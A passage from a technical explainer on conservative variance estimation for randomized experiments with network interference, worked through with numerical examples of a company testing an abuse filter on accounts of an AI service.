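The problem of impossible pairs of different units first arose in survey sampling. If researchers interview one household per district, two households in the same district never appear together in the sample. If they pick every tenth name on a list, neighbors on the list never appear together either. In *Conservative variance estimation for sampling designs with zero pairwise inclusion probabilities*, Aronow and Samii (2013) found a correction that works for any such design, and they later extended it to exposures.

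The correction relies on a special case of Young's inequality. For any two numbers x and y, (x − y)² is at least zero, and multiplying it out gives

2xy ≤ x² + y²

Expanding (x + y)² ≥ 0 gives the same limit for −2xy, so the replacement works whether the product is added or subtracted in the variance. Squares are useful because each involves only one account under one exposure. The company observes yᵢ(d)² whenever account i receives d, so 1[Dᵢ = d] × Yᵢ² / πᵢ(d) estimates it without bias. Aronow and Samii replace every unobservable product with squares in this way.

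### The full variance estimator

The complete estimator, as Aronow and Samii published it in 2017, has five parts:

V̂ = [V̂(d) + Â(d) + V̂(c) + Â(c) − 2Ĉ(d, c)] / N²

V̂(d) estimates the variance of one total from the terms that the company can observe:

V̂(d) = Σᵢ 1[Dᵢ = d] × (1 − πᵢ(d)) × (Yᵢ / πᵢ(d))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1[Dᵢ = Dⱼ = d] × (Yᵢ Yⱼ / πᵢⱼ(d, d)) × [πᵢⱼ(d, d) / (πᵢ(d) πⱼ(d)) − 1]

V̂(d) is the variance formula with each term divided by the probability of observing it. The second sum covers only pairs that can receive d together. If all pairs can, V̂(d) is unbiased and needs no correction.

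Â(d) corrects for the pairs that cannot. If mᵢ(d) is the number of other accounts that can never receive d in the same experiment as account i, then

Â(d) = Σᵢ mᵢ(d) × 1[Dᵢ = d] × Yᵢ² / πᵢ(d)

The correction thus adds an account's squared outcome once for every other account that can never have the same exposure at the same time. Under the four-way mapping with independent filtering, it adds the squared outcome of a "direct only" account with 20 contacts at least 20 times, whereas the baseline exposure needs no correction.

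Ĉ(d, c) estimates the covariance, again with squares in place of the missing products:

Ĉ(d, c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1[Dᵢ = d, Dⱼ = c] × (Yᵢ Yⱼ / πᵢⱼ(d, c)) × [πᵢⱼ(d, c) / (πᵢ(d) πⱼ(c)) − 1] − ½ Σ (1[Dᵢ = d] × Yᵢ² / πᵢ(d) + 1[Dⱼ = c] × Yⱼ² / πⱼ(c))

The first part covers pairs in which i can receive d while j receives c. The last sum covers all pairs for which this is impossible, including each account paired with itself. The self-pairs serve the same purpose as Neyman's bound. Because the variance formula subtracts the covariance, Ĉ has to err on the low side, which Young's inequality ensures on average.

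Together, these parts give Aronow and Samii's guarantee that the average of V̂ over all possible draws is at least the true variance. The average equals the true variance if any two accounts can receive every combination of the two exposures and each account has the same outcome under both exposures.

### Two users and one coin

In this example, two users message each other, and a coin flip decides which of them gets the filter. The outcome is the number of abusive messages sent in a week. Harshaw and colleagues use an experiment of the same form with two students.

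| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages if the user has the filter | 2 | 4 |
| Messages if only the other user has it | 3 | 6 |

Nobody is at baseline, so the experiment can only compare "direct only" with "indirect only". The average outcomes under these exposures are 3 and 4.5, so the true effect is −1.5. Each user has a probability of one half of receiving each exposure. If user 1 gets the filter, the company observes 2 and 6, and the estimate is (2/0.5 − 6/0.5)/2 = −4. If user 2 gets it, the company observes 4 and 3, and the estimate is 1. The two estimates average −1.5, which equals the true effect. Each is 2.5 away from that average, so the true variance is 6.25.

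The company sees only one of the two draws. The parts of the variance estimator are then as follows.

| Part | User 1 filtered | User 2 filtered | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the "direct only" total, V̂ + Â | 8 + 8 | 32 + 32 | 40 | 4 |
| Variance of the "indirect only" total, V̂ + Â | 72 + 72 | 18 + 18 | 90 | 9 |
| Minus twice the covariance | 32 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| Sum divided by N² = 4 | 48 | 25.5 | 36.75 | 6.25 |

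The variance estimate is 48 or 25.5 and averages 36.75. The company would report a standard error of 6.9 or 5.0 when the true one is 2.5.

Four missing products cause the excess. Two of them, 2 × 3 and 4 × 6, pair a user with herself. The two numbers in each pair are close together, so replacing the products with squares adds only 1.25 to the average variance estimate. The other two, 2 × 4 and 3 × 6, pair different users under the same exposure. The true variance subtracts these products, but the estimator adds the squares that replace them, which raises the average estimate by 29.25. So nearly all the excess comes from the link between the two users.

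The company can easily avoid part of this overestimate. Message counts are never negative, so leaving out a negative pair term can only make the estimate larger. The company can therefore drop both Â terms and keep the estimate conservative, which lowers its average from 36.75 to 20.5. Harshaw and colleagues also prove that some valid bounds are never larger than Aronow and Samii's and are sometimes smaller.

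### Exposure probabilities and steadier estimates in practice

The variance estimator needs a probability for each account and each relevant pair of accounts. In a tiny experiment, a computer can list all the possible assignments. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) does this with the R package *interference* for ten units, two of them treated, which gives 45 assignments. In larger experiments, the same computer reruns of the assignment that estimate each account's exposure probabilities can also estimate the pair probabilities.

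A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, but most of them can be ignored. If the company filters accounts independently and effects pass only between contacts, the exposures of accounts more than two steps apart are independent, so their brackets are zero. If an account and its contacts each have 20 contacts, the account has at most 400 relevant partners. A combination may be missing from the reruns because it is impossible or only because it is rare. The analyst can often tell which from the network itself, as in the table of linked accounts.

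The Horvitz-Thompson estimate can be erratic even when the probabilities are exact. When person 1 in the line of four sees the advertisement, the two controls have scores of 6 and 2 and weights of 4 and 2, respectively. The estimated control average is (24 + 4)/4 = 7, which is higher than either score. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the two weights, 6, instead of by the number of people, and gives 4.7.

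The Hájek estimate is steadier than the Horvitz-Thompson estimate but somewhat biased. Over the four draws, the Hájek estimates of the indirect effect range from −1.7 to 1.3, compared with −5.5 to 3 for Horvitz-Thompson, but they average −0.17 when the true effect is −1. The bias shrinks in large experiments. In Aronow and Samii's school simulation, it was too small to see, and the spread of the estimated direct effect fell from 0.10 to 0.07. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) repeats an older finding that the Hájek estimator has the smaller variance when outcomes are close to their mean and the number of sampled units is not fixed. The second condition usually holds in a filter test because the number of accounts at baseline changes from draw to draw.

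To calculate the standard error of a Hájek estimate, the analyst replaces each account's outcome in the variance formula with the difference between that outcome and the estimated average. This is a large-sample approximation, so the guarantee for small experiments no longer strictly applies.

A company with good records can also predict each account's outcome from past behavior before the test, then analyze the prediction errors instead of the raw outcomes. This keeps the guarantee. Suppose it had predicted 3 messages for user 1 and 5 for user 2, regardless of which one got the filter. The two possible estimates would be −2 and −1, which still average −1.5. The true variance would fall from 6.25 to 0.25, and the average variance estimate from 36.75 to 2.75. The company has to fix the predictions in advance, because the estimate stays unbiased only if the random draw doesn't affect them.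 But prediction errors can be negative, so the company could no longer safely drop the Â terms.

### What the guarantee requires

A conservative variance and a valid 95% confidence interval are different achievements, and the interval needs more premises.

| Premise | What it means in a filter test | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Known random assignment | The company drew the filters at random with probabilities it knows | Conservative variance and interval |
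| Correct exposure mapping | An account has the same outcome under all assignments that give it the same label | Conservative variance and interval |
| Positive exposure probabilities | Every account in the comparison could have received either exposure | Conservative variance and interval |
| Bounded outcomes and weights | Neither outcomes nor weights grow without limit in larger tests | Interval only |
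| Limited dependence | Each account's exposure is tied to those of a limited number of others | Interval only |
| Non-vanishing variance | N times the true variance settles at a number above zero | Interval only |

The three premises for a conservative variance don't require a minimum number of accounts, so the guarantee holds even for two. Accounts don't have to be independent or similar, and joint exposure probabilities can be zero. But the company must have randomized. If it switched filters on in response to complaints, it would not know the exposure probabilities, and the weights would be guesses. The mapping is the hardest premise to check, and if it leaves out a spillover, both the estimate and its standard error can be wrong.

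Even when all three premises hold, the variance estimate is conservative only on average, and a particular draw can give an estimate that is too small. Suppose user 1 sends 4 abusive messages if only user 2 has the filter, and both users otherwise send none. If user 1 gets the filter, the company observes two zeros and calculates a standard error of zero, although the true standard error is 2. The other draw gives a variance estimate of 24, so the average estimate is 12, which is above the true variance of 4, as guaranteed. For rare kinds of abuse, a company could easily get a draw with only zeros.

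In a large test, the remaining premises largely remove this problem. With bounded outcomes and limited dependence, the variance estimate settles near its average, which is at least the true variance. If the variance is also non-vanishing, the distribution of the effect estimate approaches a bell curve, and the usual interval, τ̂ ± 1.96√V̂, contains the true effect in at least 95% of draws. The premise of non-vanishing variance mainly excludes degenerate cases, such as a test in which every outcome is zero.

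Limited dependence is more demanding. Aronow and Samii show that it holds if the company filters accounts independently, effects pass only between contacts, and the number of contacts per account stays below some fixed limit as the test grows. The earlier example, in which 1,000 accounts share one popular contact, shows why the limit matters. The estimated total is zero in the one draw out of ten when the popular account gets the filter, and close to 1,111 in the others. These estimates form two separate clusters rather than a bell curve, so there is no reason to expect an interval of two standard errors to cover the true total 95% of the time. Limited dependence fails completely if changing one account's treatment changes the exposure of every other account.

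## How much too large the variance estimate is

Aronow and Samii's guarantee sets no upper limit on the variance estimate. Even if the exposure mapping is correct, an estimate can average 1% too large or ten times too large and still satisfy the guarantee.

Aronow and Samii measured the excess in their simulation on friendships from 144 school classes. They compared the method's standard errors over 500 runs with the actual spread of the estimates.

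| Effect relative to baseline | True spread | Average reported standard error | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect only | 0.04 | 0.05 | 96.0% |
| Direct only | 0.10 | 0.19 | 98.6% |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.28 | 99.0% |

For the effect of both exposures together, the average standard error was 2.2 times the true spread, so the variance estimate was about 4.6 times the true variance. For indirect exposure the excess was small, because that effect involves few unobservable products. Comparing both exposures with baseline creates such products for every friendship.

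The 99.0% coverage also suggests that in some runs the standard error was not too large. An interval based on the average standard error of 0.28 would extend more than four true standard deviations to either side of the estimate. If the estimates followed a bell curve, it would miss the true effect fewer than 3 times in 100,000, but 5 of the 500 intervals missed it. Either the method reported a much smaller standard error in those runs, or some estimates were further from the true effect than a bell curve would predict.

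### Where the excess comes from

The excess has an exact formula, which Leung (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference*, sets out in an appendix. In the notation used so far, N² times the excess is the sum of four parts:

Σᵢ [yᵢ(d) − yᵢ(c)]²

\+ ½ Σ [yᵢ(d) + yⱼ(d)]², over pairs that can never both receive d

\+ ½ Σ [yᵢ(c) + yⱼ(c)]², over pairs that can never both receive c

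\+ Σ [yᵢ(d) − yⱼ(c)]², over pairs in which i can never receive d while j receives c

The pairs are ordered, so accounts 1 and 2 appear both as (1, 2) and as (2, 1). For the two users who share one coin flip, the four parts are 5, 36, 81 and 0. They add to 122, and dividing by N² = 4 gives 30.5, the gap between the true variance of 6.25 and the average estimate of 36.75.

Pairs of accounts that can never have the same exposure together inflate the variance estimate especially strongly, because the formula adds their outcomes before squaring. If both accounts make 5 images a week whatever their exposure, such a pair contributes (5 + 5)² = 100. If the two accounts can never have different exposures, the formula squares the difference between their outcomes, which is zero in this example. Analyzing prediction errors instead of raw counts helps so much because the errors lie on both sides of zero,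 which makes their sums much smaller.

Sävje worked out how the excess changes as an experiment grows. In a test with limited dependence, the true variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so N times the variance approaches a constant. But N times Aronow and Samii's estimate generally grows without bound unless the share of impossible pairs falls at least as fast as 1/N, which means the average number of impossible partners per account must stay below a fixed limit.

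For the global effect, every contact is an impossible partner, so this condition limits how densely connected the users can be. Suppose a service grows from one million to four million users. If each user keeps the same number of contacts, the excess falls to about a quarter. If each user's contacts double, the excess falls only to about half. If contacts grow in proportion to the service, the excess doesn't shrink, and the company gains little from the extra data.

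Even the indirect effect has this problem in a closed group. In a workspace of 1,000 employees who are all contacts of each other and have no outside contacts, an employee can be at baseline only if nobody in the workspace has the filter. No colleague can then be indirectly exposed, so each account has 999 impossible partners. Sävje offers no remedy for the growing excess in the variance estimate.

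### One square instead of four

Some of the excess is avoidable. Statisticians call a bound inadmissible if another valid bound is never larger and is smaller for some outcomes. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Harshaw and colleagues prove that Aronow and Samii's bound is inadmissible among bounds built from squares and products of outcomes. Neyman's bound is admissible for an ordinary experiment with two equal groups and no interference.

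The two-user example shows how a better bound works. Let a₁ and a₂ be the numbers of messages the users send when they have the filter themselves, and b₁ and b₂ the numbers when only the other user has it. The company can never observe a₁a₂, b₁b₂, a₁b₁ or a₂b₂. Aronow and Samii deal with each product separately, so they add four squares to the variance:

¼ [(a₁ + a₂)² + (b₁ + b₂)² + (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²] = ¼ (36 + 81 + 1 + 4) = 30.5

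A single square removes all four products at once:

¼ (a₁ + a₂ − b₁ − b₂)² = ¼ (2 + 4 − 3 − 6)² = 2.25

Adding 2.25 to the true variance of 6.25 gives a bound of 8.5 instead of 36.75. This is well below the 20.5 from dropping the Â terms. The single square also works for outcomes of either sign.

To estimate this bound, the company squares its estimate of the effect. The two possible estimates are −4 and 1, so the variance estimate is 16 or 1, which averages 8.5. The standard error is then 4 or 1, and 1 is well below the true value of 2.5. With Aronow and Samii's estimator, the standard error is 6.9 or 5.0, which is too large in both draws. A tighter bound is still conservative on average, but it lacks that extra safety margin.

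### Searching for a smaller bound

With thousands of accounts, nobody can find such a square by hand. Harshaw and colleagues turn the task into an optimization problem with four steps.

1. Write the variance as a sum of products of potential outcomes, each with a known weight. N accounts with two exposures have 2N potential outcomes, so the weights form a matrix with 2N rows and 2N columns. The company can calculate the matrix from the design before the test.
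2. Mark every product that the company can never observe.
3. Consider all the matrices that could be added to cancel the weights of the marked products. Keep only those that can never lower the variance, whatever the outcomes are. In the two-user example, the four squares and the single square both qualify.
4. Choose the smallest of these matrices by some measure of size, and estimate the resulting bound from the data.

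Bounds that are small for some outcomes are large for others, so the best bound depends on how its size is measured. Minimizing the trace norm gives the best average performance over possible outcomes, minimizing the operator norm limits the worst case, and the Frobenius norm is a compromise. The company can also guess the outcomes, for example from the number of abusive images each account made last month, and minimize the bound for outcomes like those. A bad guess makes the intervals wider than necessary, but the estimator stays conservative on average.

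The company has to choose the bound before it sees the outcomes. If it calculated several variance estimates and reported the smallest, it would tend to pick one that was too small by chance, and the reported estimate could be anti-conservative.

Harshaw and colleagues tested the approach on data from the anti-conflict program in 56 schools. They used 2,906 of the selected students and simulated the random draw five million times. The next table gives the excess as a percentage of the true variance. The optimized column covers two versions that use only a norm, one that uses a guess about the outcomes, and one that combines a guess with a norm.

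| Effect relative to no exposure | Outcomes | Aronow and Samii's excess | Optimized excess | Narrower intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Invented | 405% | 3–11% | 54–55% |
| Direct only | Two recorded outcomes mixed | 278% | 74–77% | 32% |
| Direct only | Disciplinary record | 204% | 5–9% | 40–42% |
| Direct only | Wearing a program wristband | 86% | 3–6% | 25–26% |
| Indirect only | Invented | 511% | 3% | 59% |
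| Indirect only | Two recorded outcomes mixed | 319% | 95–97% | 32% |

An excess of 405% makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be. If that ratio stayed the same in a larger test, the company would need about five times as many accounts to get an interval as narrow as the true variance would give.

The invented outcomes are a best case for the optimization, because Harshaw and colleagues generated them from age, height, weight, gender and grade, and supplied a nearly correct guess. The trace norm, which uses no guess, still brought the excess down to 11%. The mixed outcomes are harder because each student's "effect" is the difference between two unrelated things: whether the student wore the wristband (the outcome under direct exposure) and the student's disciplinary record (the outcome under no exposure). In the rows with a single recorded outcome, the effect is zero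 for every student. A real filter would probably fall between these cases, because it would affect some accounts more than others.

The excess for the indirect effect is much larger than in Aronow and Samii's simulation because "no exposure" here means attending a school without the program. One student can therefore never be indirectly exposed while a schoolmate is unexposed, and the average student has about 50 schoolmates in the analysis. A company that left whole countries out of a filter test would create millions of pairs of accounts with the same restriction. Some of the resulting uncertainty would be real, because all the accounts in a country share one draw, but Aronow and Samii's estimator would add a large excess.

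The optimized estimates fall below the true variance more often than Aronow and Samii's estimate does. For the direct effect with invented outcomes, Aronow and Samii's estimate had a mean of 5.0 times the true variance and a standard deviation of 0.8 times the true variance, so it was rarely too small. The best optimized estimate had a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.35 on the same scale, so it would be too small in many single experiments. Its 95% intervals still contained the true effect in 95.5% of draws, while Aronow and Samii's contained it in virtually all of them.

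The result can also depend on technical settings. Harshaw and colleagues treated pairs of exposures with a joint probability below 0.2% as impossible, because rare pairs make the estimate erratic. When they raised this cutoff to 0.4% with the invented outcomes, the excess rose from 5% to 143% for the version based only on a guess, while the other three versions stayed at or below 21%. Harshaw and colleagues suspect a fault in the numerical solver. A company could catch such a failure by trying several versions on data from before the test.

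### Running the search on millions of accounts

The optimization problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Harshaw and colleagues therefore call it tractable, but they warn that it may be "practically challenging" to implement. They used Sweden's national supercomputing resources for their computations.

For 2,906 students, the matrix has 5,812 rows and about 34 million entries. For a million accounts, it would have two million rows and four trillion entries, taking 32 terabytes to store in full. Standard solvers also repeatedly decompose the whole matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so each step would take about 40 million times as long as in the school test. A specialized solver could exploit the many zero weights in a sparse network, but the general method cannot run on a large AI service in its current form.

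It can run if the accounts divide into groups with no links between them and an independent draw in each. A company that sells its assistant to businesses might have 1,000 workspaces of 1,000 accounts each, whose members deal only with one another. The company could then solve 1,000 problems, each smaller than the school test.

If the company analyzed a sample of only 2,906 of a million accounts, the true standard error would grow about 19-fold, assuming limited dependence, whereas the optimization narrowed the intervals by a factor of at most 2.4 in the school test. A company with one large, connected network would therefore do better to keep all its data and accept the wider intervals, or to use a simpler estimator.

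### A simpler formula for independent assignment

Leung studies an estimator that needs no joint exposure probabilities. Let Zᵢ be account i's contribution to the effect estimate, so that τ̂ is the average of all the Zᵢ:

Zᵢ = 1[Dᵢ = d] × Yᵢ / πᵢ(d) − 1[Dᵢ = c] × Yᵢ / πᵢ(c)

The variance estimate is then

V̂ = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Zᵢ − τ̂)(Zⱼ − τ̂), over pairs at most b links apart, including each account paired with itself

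If the mapping is correct and effects pass only between contacts, b is 2, because accounts farther apart than that have independent exposures. The company needs only a list of the accounts within that distance of each account, so the calculation is feasible for millions of accounts if the network is sparse.

In large samples, Leung's estimator has no excess if the effect is the same for every account, but Aronow and Samii's still does. Without interference, Aronow and Samii's excess is larger than Leung's by τ²/N, the squared average effect divided by the number of accounts. In Leung's simulations with interference, his estimator's excess was positive but could be "notably smaller" than Aronow and Samii's, though he does not claim that it is always smaller.

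The formula has stricter conditions. The company has to filter accounts independently, and the guarantee applies only to large networks that are not too dense. As a rough guide, the average number of accounts within two links must be small compared with √N, which is 1,000 for a million accounts. If each account has 20 contacts, up to 400 others can lie within two links, which is near that limit.

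The variance estimate fails completely in very dense networks. The deviations Zᵢ − τ̂ always add up to zero, so if every account is within two links of every other, V̂ is exactly zero whatever the data are. This happens whenever a single account is a contact of all the others.

Leung's estimator also requires independent assignment. Harshaw and colleagues applied it to the school experiment, which did not assign students independently. For the direct effect, it understated the variance by 22% to 71%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 69% to 91% of draws. They note that Leung never recommended it for such a design, and they regard their method and Leung's as complementary. For a safety measure that a company switches on by an independent coin flip for each account, Leung's estimator is the more practical choice, as long as the company first checks how many accounts lie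 within two links of each other.

### Better-balanced draws and covariate adjustment

A company can also reduce the true variance by rerandomizing, which means repeating the random draw until the filtered and unfiltered accounts are similar in characteristics it chose beforehand. *Rerandomization under Interference* (Yuan, Li and Li, 2026) extends this method to experiments with spillovers. The company could balance past abuse and the share of each account's contacts that have the filter, recalculating that share for every draw.

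The gain depends on how much of the estimate's variance these characteristics explain. Suppose they explain 40% of it, and the company balances two characteristics and accepts only the best 1% of draws. According to Yuan and colleagues' formula, the variance falls by almost 40% in large samples. If the characteristics explain nothing, the variance stays the same.

This result requires limited dependence, but not a correct exposure mapping. If effects pass only between contacts, the largest number of contacts any account has must grow more slowly than the fourth root of N (about 32 for a million accounts). To calculate a conservative standard error, the company also needs a graph that links every pair of accounts whose results might depend on each other. The graph can include unnecessary links, but it must not miss any of these pairs. Yuan and colleagues solve another optimization problem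 to adjust an existing conservative variance estimate for the rejected draws. The adjusted estimate is often much smaller.

Their method estimates the EATE, the average effect of an account's own filter. It can therefore make an ordinary filter test more precise, but it does not estimate the effect on users without the filter.

The alternative is to leave the draw unchanged and adjust for the same characteristics afterward with a regression. Without interference, suitable forms of regression adjustment never make a large experiment less precise. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Gao and Ding that they can under interference. Regression reduces each account's unexplained variation, but the variance of the estimate also depends on how the accounts vary together, and the adjustment can increase that part.

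Other recent estimators restore the assurance with stronger assumptions about the spillovers. Yuan and colleagues describe versions for effects that fade with distance in the network, for random networks, and for outcomes that depend only on small combinations of treatments. They warn that these assurances can fail if the assumption is wrong. Predictions that the company fixes before the test avoid this risk to the guarantee, but poor predictions can still make the intervals wider than they would be without adjustment.

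## When the exposure mapping misses a spillover

A safety measure can easily violate the assumption that an account has the same outcome under every assignment that gives it the same label. A refused user may switch to a second account that the company has not linked to the first, or the filter may stop an account whose images thousands of strangers were copying. Sävje notes that analysts cannot verify the assumption and often have reason to doubt it.

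*Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) distinguishes errors in the interference set, which lists the units whose treatments matter, from errors in the rule that turns those treatments into an exposure. A company that misses the second account has the wrong interference set. If it records only whether any contact has the filter, but the number of contacts with the filter matters, it has the wrong rule. The paper adds that analysts often choose a rule because it is simple, not because it describes how the interference works.

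### What the estimate still measures

Even with a wrong mapping, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate has a clear meaning. Let Z be the assignment that the company happens to draw, and let ȳᵢ(d) be account i's average outcome over all the assignments that give it label d, weighted by how likely each one is:

ȳᵢ(d) = E[yᵢ(Z) | Dᵢ = d]

Sävje calls the average of ȳᵢ(d) − ȳᵢ(c) over all accounts the expected exposure effect. The estimator is unbiased for this effect, however wrong the mapping is, because the earlier proof still holds when ȳᵢ(d) replaces the fixed outcome yᵢ(d).

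Aronow and Samii had derived the same average, but they warned that their results on standard errors and confidence intervals do not automatically apply to it.

The expected exposure effect depends on the design, so it can differ from the effect of a launch. Suppose every account has five contacts, and each filtered contact prevents one abusive image a week per 100 unfiltered accounts. The company uses the four-way mapping, which records whether an account has any filtered contacts but not how many.

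| | 10% of accounts filtered | 50% filtered | All five contacts filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of filtered contacts, if at least one | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Effect per 100 unfiltered accounts | −1.2 | −2.6 | −5 |

The estimates from the 10% and 50% tests would each be right on average for their own design, but neither gives the −5 that applies when every contact has the filter.

Aronow and colleagues compare mappings that are too coarse, like this one, with mappings that are too fine. A mapping that tracks contacts of contacts when only direct contacts matter can still give an unbiased estimate of the intended effect, but it uses fewer accounts, so a company that adds labels to be safe can quickly run out of data. If each account also has 20 contacts of contacts, the share of accounts at baseline in the 10% test falls from 53% to about 6%, because none of those 20 can have the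 filter either.

### One supplier and 10,000 users

A missed spillover can distort the standard error more than the estimate. Suppose each of 10,000 users in a test has a one-half chance of getting the filter. The filter prevents 0.1 harms per filtered user, but only if the one additional account that supplies the abusive content also has the filter. That account is assigned the filter independently, also with probability one-half. The company does not know about the supplier and uses an exposure mapping based only on each user's own treatment.

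To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the company correctly predicted before the test how many harms each user would experience without the filter. The outcome is the number of harms prevented, which is 0.1 for a filtered user if the supplier also has the filter and zero otherwise.

If the supplier and 5,000 users have the filter, the estimate is (5,000 × 0.1/0.5)/10,000 = 0.1. If the supplier does not have it, the estimate is zero. The estimates average 0.05 and differ from that average by about 0.05, so the true standard error is 0.05.

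The reported standard error is much smaller. Under the company's mapping, all users have independent exposures, so the terms for pairs of different users are zero. Each filtered user adds 0.02 through the ordinary variance term and 0.02 through the correction for never seeing the same user both with and without the filter. The total for 5,000 users is 200, and dividing by 10,000² gives a variance of 0.000002 and a standard error of 0.0014.

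| | Supplier has the filter | Supplier does not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | about 0.1 | 0 |
| Reported standard error | 0.0014 | 0 |
| Reported 95% interval | 0.097 to 0.103 | only 0 |
| True standard error | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Neither interval contains the expected exposure effect of 0.05. The global effect is 0.1, because a full launch would include the supplier. Half of the time, the company estimates the global effect correctly by luck. The other half of the time, it concludes that the filter does nothing and reports no uncertainty.

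A larger test makes this worse. With a million users, the reported standard error falls to 0.00014 when the supplier has the filter, but the true one stays at 0.05. The company can't detect the problem in its data, because when the supplier has the filter, the results look exactly as they would if the filter always worked. Randomization tests can sometimes detect a missed spillover by checking whether users' outcomes vary with other people's treatments, but they can't here, because the supplier's treatment is the same for everybody within one draw.

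The expected exposure effect can also be much smaller than the global effect. If the company filtered 10% of accounts instead of half, the supplier would have the filter in one draw out of ten. The expected exposure effect would be 0.01, a tenth of the benefit of a full launch.

### Why the variance estimate can be too small

The variance of an unbiased estimate is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

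Var τ̂ = E[τ̂²] − τ²

The company knows τ̂², so it needs to estimate only τ², which is a sum of products of average outcomes, such as ȳᵢ(d) × ȳⱼ(d). Aronow and Samii's estimator uses observed products where they are available and squares elsewhere.

With a correct mapping, the observed products are right on average because each outcome under a given exposure is a fixed number. In the supplier example, the outcomes also depend on whether the supplier has the filter. The product for two filtered users is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the supplier has it and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.005. The product of their average outcomes is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The estimator therefore subtracts about twice as much as it should, which removes almost all of the variance from its estimate.

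Sävje works out the resulting bias exactly. In the notation used here, the average variance estimate minus the true variance is

B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + 2B₄(d, c) − B₄(d, d) − B₄(c, c)

The first two parts are the excess that exists even when the mapping is correct, now calculated from average outcomes. The other parts involve the specification error, εᵢ = Yᵢ − ȳᵢ(Dᵢ), the gap between an account's observed outcome and its average outcome under the same label.

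| Part | Where it comes from | Effect on the variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | The company never sees one account under both exposures | Zero or upward |
| B₂ | Some pairs of accounts can never have the relevant exposures together | Zero or upward |
| B₃ | The squares used for those pairs also pick up the accounts' specification errors | Zero or upward |
| B₄ | Specification errors distort the products for pairs the company can observe | Either direction |

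B₃ adds the variance of an account's specification error once for every pair of exposures that that account and another cannot have at the same time. The errors under those exposures therefore do not interact in the true variance, so this part of B₃ is entirely excess.

B₄ measures how far the observed products are from the products that the company needs:

B₄(d, c) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (E[Yᵢ Yⱼ | Dᵢ = d, Dⱼ = c] − ȳᵢ(d) ȳⱼ(c))

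The sum covers only pairs that can have the two exposures together. B₄(d, d) and B₄(c, c) are defined the same way, for pairs in which both units have exposure d and pairs in which both have exposure c.

Sävje describes the danger as negative dependence between specification errors. In his formula, this applies to pairs with different exposures, where a negative B₄(d, c) lowers the variance estimate. For pairs with the same exposure, the sign reverses, so outcomes that rise and fall together make the estimate too small. This happens with the supplier, where B₄ for two filtered users is almost exactly 0.0025, B₁ is only 0.00000025, and the other parts are zero. The variance estimate averages 0.000001, but the true variance is 0.0025, which is 2,500 times larger.

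Sävje also asks how much of the dependence an analyst could explain by looking at the other account's exposure. In the supplier example, that exposure explains none of it, because one user's filter gives no information about whether another user's filter will work. He compares this to a vaccine trial so large that some assignments produce herd immunity and others do not. Whether one household is vaccinated reveals little about whether the trial produced herd immunity, though herd immunity affects everyone.

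Sävje proves that, even with large specification errors, the estimate in a large test settles near the expected exposure effect if the exposures are not too dependent on each other and the average dependence between pairs of specification errors shrinks toward zero. In a large market, for example, every customer affects the price everyone pays, but each customer's effect is usually tiny. The errors remain dependent if the market has two stable states and the random assignment decides between them, because everyone's outcome then changes at once. An online norm could behave the same way if a filter only sometimes stops a trend early.

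An ordinary confidence interval requires stricter conditions. Sävje's proof that the estimate keeps its usual bell-curve distribution assumes that specification errors are negligible compared with the randomness of the assignment. He recommends caution in relying on this result.

### When misuse moves between accounts

Displacement can push the variance estimate in the other direction. Suppose each of 5,000 people has two accounts and would make one abusive image a week on each. If only one account gets the filter, its owner makes both images on the other account, and if both get it, the owner makes none. The company filters each account with probability one half and does not know which accounts share an owner.

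With Horvitz-Thompson weights, each image on an unfiltered account contributes −2 to the estimated effect. The variance estimator adds four times the square of each account's image count.

| Filtered accounts | Probability | Images | Contribution to the effect | Contribution to the variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 1 on each account | −4 | 8 |
| One | 1/2 | 2 on the unfiltered account | −4 | 16 |
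| Both | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | −3 | 10 |

The true variance of a person's contribution is 3, but the estimate averages 10. Of the excess of 7, 4.5 comes from B₁ and 2.5 from the missed dependence. An unfiltered account makes 1.5 images on average, so the company needs the product 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But when both of a person's accounts are unfiltered, each makes only one image, so the company observes a product of 1. The estimator therefore subtracts too little, which is an error in the conservative direction.

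Yet the company would reach the wrong conclusion about a launch. Across all 10,000 accounts, the estimated effect is −1.5 images per account, with an interval from about −1.54 to −1.46. The reported standard error is about 0.022, and the true one is 0.012. Nothing could be displaced under a full launch, which would prevent one image per account, so the global effect is −1. The reported standard error is conservative for the expected exposure effect, not the global effect.

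Whether the missed dependence raises or lowers the variance estimate also depends on how the company records outcomes. If it subtracts a prediction of one image from each account's count, the average variance estimate falls from 10 to 6. The missed dependence now lowers the estimate by 1.5, because the fall in images on a filtered account coincides with a rise on its partner. B₁ is large enough to keep the average estimate above the true variance of 3.

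Displacement through one shared account is much more dangerous. Suppose every refused user sends requests to the same account, whose owner makes the images for them, and the company counts each image against the person who asked for it. A user's filter then prevents harm only if the shared account has the filter too. The arithmetic is the same as in the supplier example, so the reported standard error is again far too small. Before trusting the interval, a company needs to know whether displaced misuse spreads over many separate accounts or passes through a few shared ones.

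A hidden shared account also undermines a common way of making predictions. Analysts often train a prediction model on one half of a test's data and apply it to the other half, so that no account's own outcome influences its prediction. Sävje points out that a missed spillover can link two halves that look separate. A company that suspects such a spillover should use predictions made before the test.

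### Treating suspected pairs as never observed together

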